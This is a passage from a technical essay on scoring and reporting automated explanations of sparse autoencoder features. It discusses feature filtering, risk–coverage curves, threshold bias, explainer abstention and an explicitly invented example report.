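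The ten active examples for each neuron were sampled in proportion to activation strength. Suppose nine tenths of a neuron's active examples have an activation of 1 and the rest have an activation of 10. The strongest tenth then supplies 53 percent of the active test items (100/190). Delisle and Tan instead sample from all four quarters of the activation range. They set the boundaries between quarters using the articles used for explanations, so the test data don't affect the boundaries.

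### A filter that most features fail

Researchers sometimes remove unclear features before scoring. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain an SAE feature from its decoder direction, without exemplars. They needed reliable explanations to train on, so they first examined Neuronpedia's explanations of 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B.

For 155 of the 200 features, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate explanation and 22 an inaccurate one. So only 11.5 percent of all 200 features had both a clear pattern and an accurate explanation.

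Meng and colleagues then used a language model to filter the explanations in two stages. The model rated how consistent the examples were and how specific the explanation was, each on a scale of 1 to 5, and judged whether each example fitted the explanation.

| Stage | Examples | Lowest rating allowed | Share of examples that must fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | up to 12 | 3 | 75% |
| Second, standard for training | up to 8 | 4 | 87.5% |
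| Second, "gold" standard | up to 8 | 5 | 87.5% |

All the reported scores come from features that met the training or gold standard. In random samples, the best model's explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52 percent of features that met the training standard and 56 percent of those that met the gold standard. Agreement was 81 percent for gold-standard features with low index numbers, which the SAE's training method favours.

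Meng and colleagues don't report what share of features passed the filter, but the sizes of their data sets allow a rough estimate. For each SAE, they set aside 2,200 features for testing and used the largest training set available out of 12,000, 24,000 and 48,000. The SAE they had examined by hand had enough features for only the 12,000 set, so between about 14,200 and 26,200 of its 262,144 features must have passed, or 5 to 10 percent. This is close to the 11.5 percent from the manual check. Another SAE for the same model had enough for the 48,000 set, so at least 19 percent of its features passed.

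The filter is useful because matching a wrong explanation should not count as success. But the trained model writes an explanation for any direction it receives, including those of features with no visible pattern, so its explained share is 100 percent. The scores cover at most about 10 percent of the features in the SAE examined by hand.

The scores may also be inflated within the filtered set. The same language model filtered the features and judged the agreement, so features it could easily interpret were more likely to enter the test. It was also instructed to accept explanations broader or narrower than Neuronpedia's, so "animals" would count as agreeing with "lizards".

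### Risk–coverage curves

Machine learning researchers have long studied systems that can decline to answer, an approach called selective classification. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow. In the simplest version of Chow's approach, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for declining, so the system should decline whenever the probability of an error exceeds d. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), El-Yaniv and Wiener found such penalties too hard to quantify in many cases, so they studied the trade-off between risk and coverage instead.

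For explanations, let gᵢ be the confidence that component i has a good explanation, and let ℓᵢ be its loss, such as 1 minus its score. If the explainer abstains whenever the confidence is below t, then for N components

coverage = (number of components with gᵢ ≥ t) / N and

risk = (sum of ℓᵢ over these components) / (number of these components).

Lowering t from its highest value adds one component after another and traces the risk–coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 paper. The risk starts low and rises as less certain components enter if the confidence measure is useful, but stays roughly flat if the measure is worthless. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022) describes the curve as a model's complete performance profile, since a single pair of risk and coverage is only one point on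 it.

One can choose a point on the curve by limiting the risk and maximizing coverage, or by setting a minimum coverage and minimizing the risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took the first approach with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. They guaranteed, with 99.9 percent probability, that the classifier's top five guesses would miss the correct label for at most 2 percent of the pictures it accepted. To meet this limit, the classifier declined a little over 40 percent of the pictures.

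An image classifier must answer or abstain without access to the correct label. The confidence gᵢ should likewise depend only on the exemplars or on separate validation items. If researchers drop explanations because of their final test scores, they are using the equivalent of the correct label, so the result isn't a risk–coverage curve in this sense.

### Comparing two explainers at equal coverage

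Suppose explainer A describes all 1,000 features in a sample with an average balanced accuracy of 0.78. Explainer B describes 600 with an average of 0.85 and abstains on the rest. B has the higher average if the 400 skipped features are left out, but if they count as chance, its average drops to (600 × 0.85 + 400 × 0.5)/1,000, or 0.71, which is below A's.

The 0.85 is a poor basis for comparison because B may have chosen the 600 easiest features. The 0.71 depends on the arbitrary score given to each abstention. If each abstention scores v, B's overall average is 0.51 + 0.4v, which exceeds 0.78 when v is above 0.675. So B is the better choice for someone who would rather have no explanation than one that scores 0.70, while A is better for someone who can use any explanation that beats chance.

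Scoring A on B's 600 features shows which of the two explains those features better. If A averages 0.88 on them, A is better even on the features B explained, and A's average on the other 400 must be 0.63. If A averages only 0.80, B explains the 600 better. A's average on the other 400 is then 0.75, so B probably abstained on many features that it could have explained.

This comparison uses B's choice of features, however, and A might have chosen others. To compare the explainers with their own choices, researchers can rank each one's explanations by confidence and score them on fresh items. These figures are consistent with the averages above:

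| Features explained | A, average score | B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 400 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 600 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 800 | 0.82 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | none |

At equal coverage, A and B score about the same, and A can also explain the other 400 features. If A's confidence had been unrelated to the quality of its explanations, A would have scored about 0.78 in every row, and B would have scored higher at 600 features. The table therefore measures both how good the explainers' explanations are and how accurately they identify their good ones.

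B's column stops at 600 because B produced no explanations for the other features. Researchers can easily avoid this gap by asking the explainer for its best guess even when it abstains, and marking that guess as an abstention. They can then complete the curve and check whether the abstentions were justified.

### Thresholds need fresh test items

A common way to abstain is to keep only explanations that score above a threshold. Even if each score is an unbiased estimate from held-out data, the average score of the explanations that pass is too high, because some passed by luck.

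Suppose the true scores of a set of explanations average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and a short test adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. If both are normally distributed, about 22 percent of the explanations will score at least 0.80 on the test. Those explanations will average 0.87 on the test but 0.77 on fresh items, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

How much the scores drop depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), which in this example is 0.08²/(0.08² + 0.10²), or 0.39. The explanations that passed scored 0.17 above the overall average on the first test, and only 39 percent of that lead remains on the second. With the ICC of 0.18 that van der Ben and colleagues found for detection on Pythia, less than a fifth of the lead would remain if both the explanations and the test items were drawn again.

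The solution is to apply the threshold to scores from one set of items and report scores from another. The second set can also support a guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's. Suppose researchers want at most 10 percent of their published explanations to score below 0.8 on a fresh test. They choose a threshold on the validation items, then run the fresh test on 100 randomly chosen explanations that passed. If at most four score below 0.8, they can be 95 percent confident that they have met this goal. If they try ten thresholds and keep whichever works best, the union bound lowers the limit to two of the 100 explanations tested for that threshold.

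### When an explainer should abstain

No published study seems to have let an explainer abstain and then reported a risk–coverage curve. (Searches of arXiv found none, but they didn't cover blogs or code repositories.)

The simplest abstention rule is an instruction in the prompt. Van der Ben and colleagues tell their explainer, "If the pattern is unclear, say so honestly." In the pipeline they describe, such an answer goes to the scorer like any other explanation. It will probably score near chance, so the average will mix abstentions with wrong explanations. A fixed reply such as "none" would let researchers count abstentions separately.

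A language model probably won't abstain often enough when asked. In *Split the Labor*, a paper on decisions based on several documents, Wu (2026) warns that a model asked for a conclusion gives one whether or not the evidence supports it. Wu also avoids asking models how confident they are, because their answers are poorly calibrated, and estimates reliability from observable facts, such as the length of a document and whether the model gave a reason based on it.

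For an SAE feature, observable signs could include the number of documents in which it fires, the score on validation items, and whether explanations from separate draws agree. Kurochkin and colleagues suggest another, token entropy, which needs no explainer at all:

token entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activations that fall on token i. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires only on "stop", and 4.6 (with natural logarithms) for one that fires equally often on 100 different tokens. In their sample, features with low entropy tended to have higher explanation scores. But abstaining on high entropy would mostly leave features for single words and remove many abstract ones, so the explained share would need a breakdown by entropy.

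An abstention rule also has to be equally strict for features with many and few exemplars. Wu gives an example that also applies to exemplars. Suppose an exemplar fits with probability 0.9 if the proposed pattern is real and 0.2 if it isn't, and one in five proposed patterns is real. If two of three exemplars fit, the probability that the pattern is real is 0.39. If two of six fit, it is 0.001. A rule that accepts any pattern with at least two matches would accept both, so it becomes more lenient as the number of exemplars grows. Meng and colleagues avoid this by requiring a minimum share of the examples to fit, but a feature with very few examples can then pass with very little evidence.

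Researchers should also record why no usable explanation exists. The closest thing to such a record is the set of categories that Kim and colleagues had experts assign. "Noisy Activation" means that a feature's examples have no coherent pattern, so abstaining is right. "Missed Context" and "Missed Syntax" mean that there is a pattern but the explanations leave it out, so trying again with a better prompt makes more sense. "Incoherent Splitting" means that two features divide one concept without a clear boundary, a problem that retraining the SAE may help with but rewriting the explanations won't.

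### A sample report

The report below is for an imaginary pipeline, and all its numbers are invented. It starts from a random sample of 1,000 features from the whole dictionary, so readers can trace every loss back to the same set. The row on explanation-free rules is there because of Chen's audit, and the row on repeated draws includes one of the two measures from van der Ben and colleagues' stability check. Scores are balanced accuracies on the final test items unless otherwise marked in the table.

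| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sample | 1,000 random features from an SAE with 16,384, including features that never fire |
| Split | 10 million tokens of web text without near-duplicates, divided by document into parts for exemplars, validation and the final test |
| Exemplars | 20 per feature, five from each quarter of its activation range |
| Final test items | 40 activating excerpts, ten from each quarter; 40 random negatives; 40 hard negatives that contain the feature's tokens; the same cropping rule for all |
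| Models | Explainer and scorer from different developers, with version numbers |
| Scorable features | 740 (150 never fired and 110 had too few examples) |
| Abstentions | 90, all because the explainer saw no pattern, leaving 650 explained features |
| Unusable scorer output | 10 features after one retry, leaving 640 scored features, or 64% of the sample |
| Score for the 640 features | 0.81 with random negatives, 0.70 with hard negatives |
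| Activation coverage | Recall of 0.86, 0.76, 0.66 and 0.52 from the strongest quarter to the weakest, 0.70 overall |
| Explanation-free baseline | 0.53 for the best rule based on excerpt length and token position; 0.51 with shuffled explanations |
| Quality threshold | 480 features scored at least 0.75 on the validation items, where they averaged 0.89; they averaged 0.86 on the final test with random negatives |
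| Best guesses for the 90 abstentions | 0.58 with random negatives |
| Score by coverage, random negatives | 0.86 at 48%, 0.81 at 64%, 0.78 at 73% with the best guesses included |
| Repeated draws | Five draws of exemplars and test items for 200 of the scorable features; ICC of 0.45 for one draw and 0.80 for the average of five; the explainer abstained every time on 14 features and sometimes on 22 |
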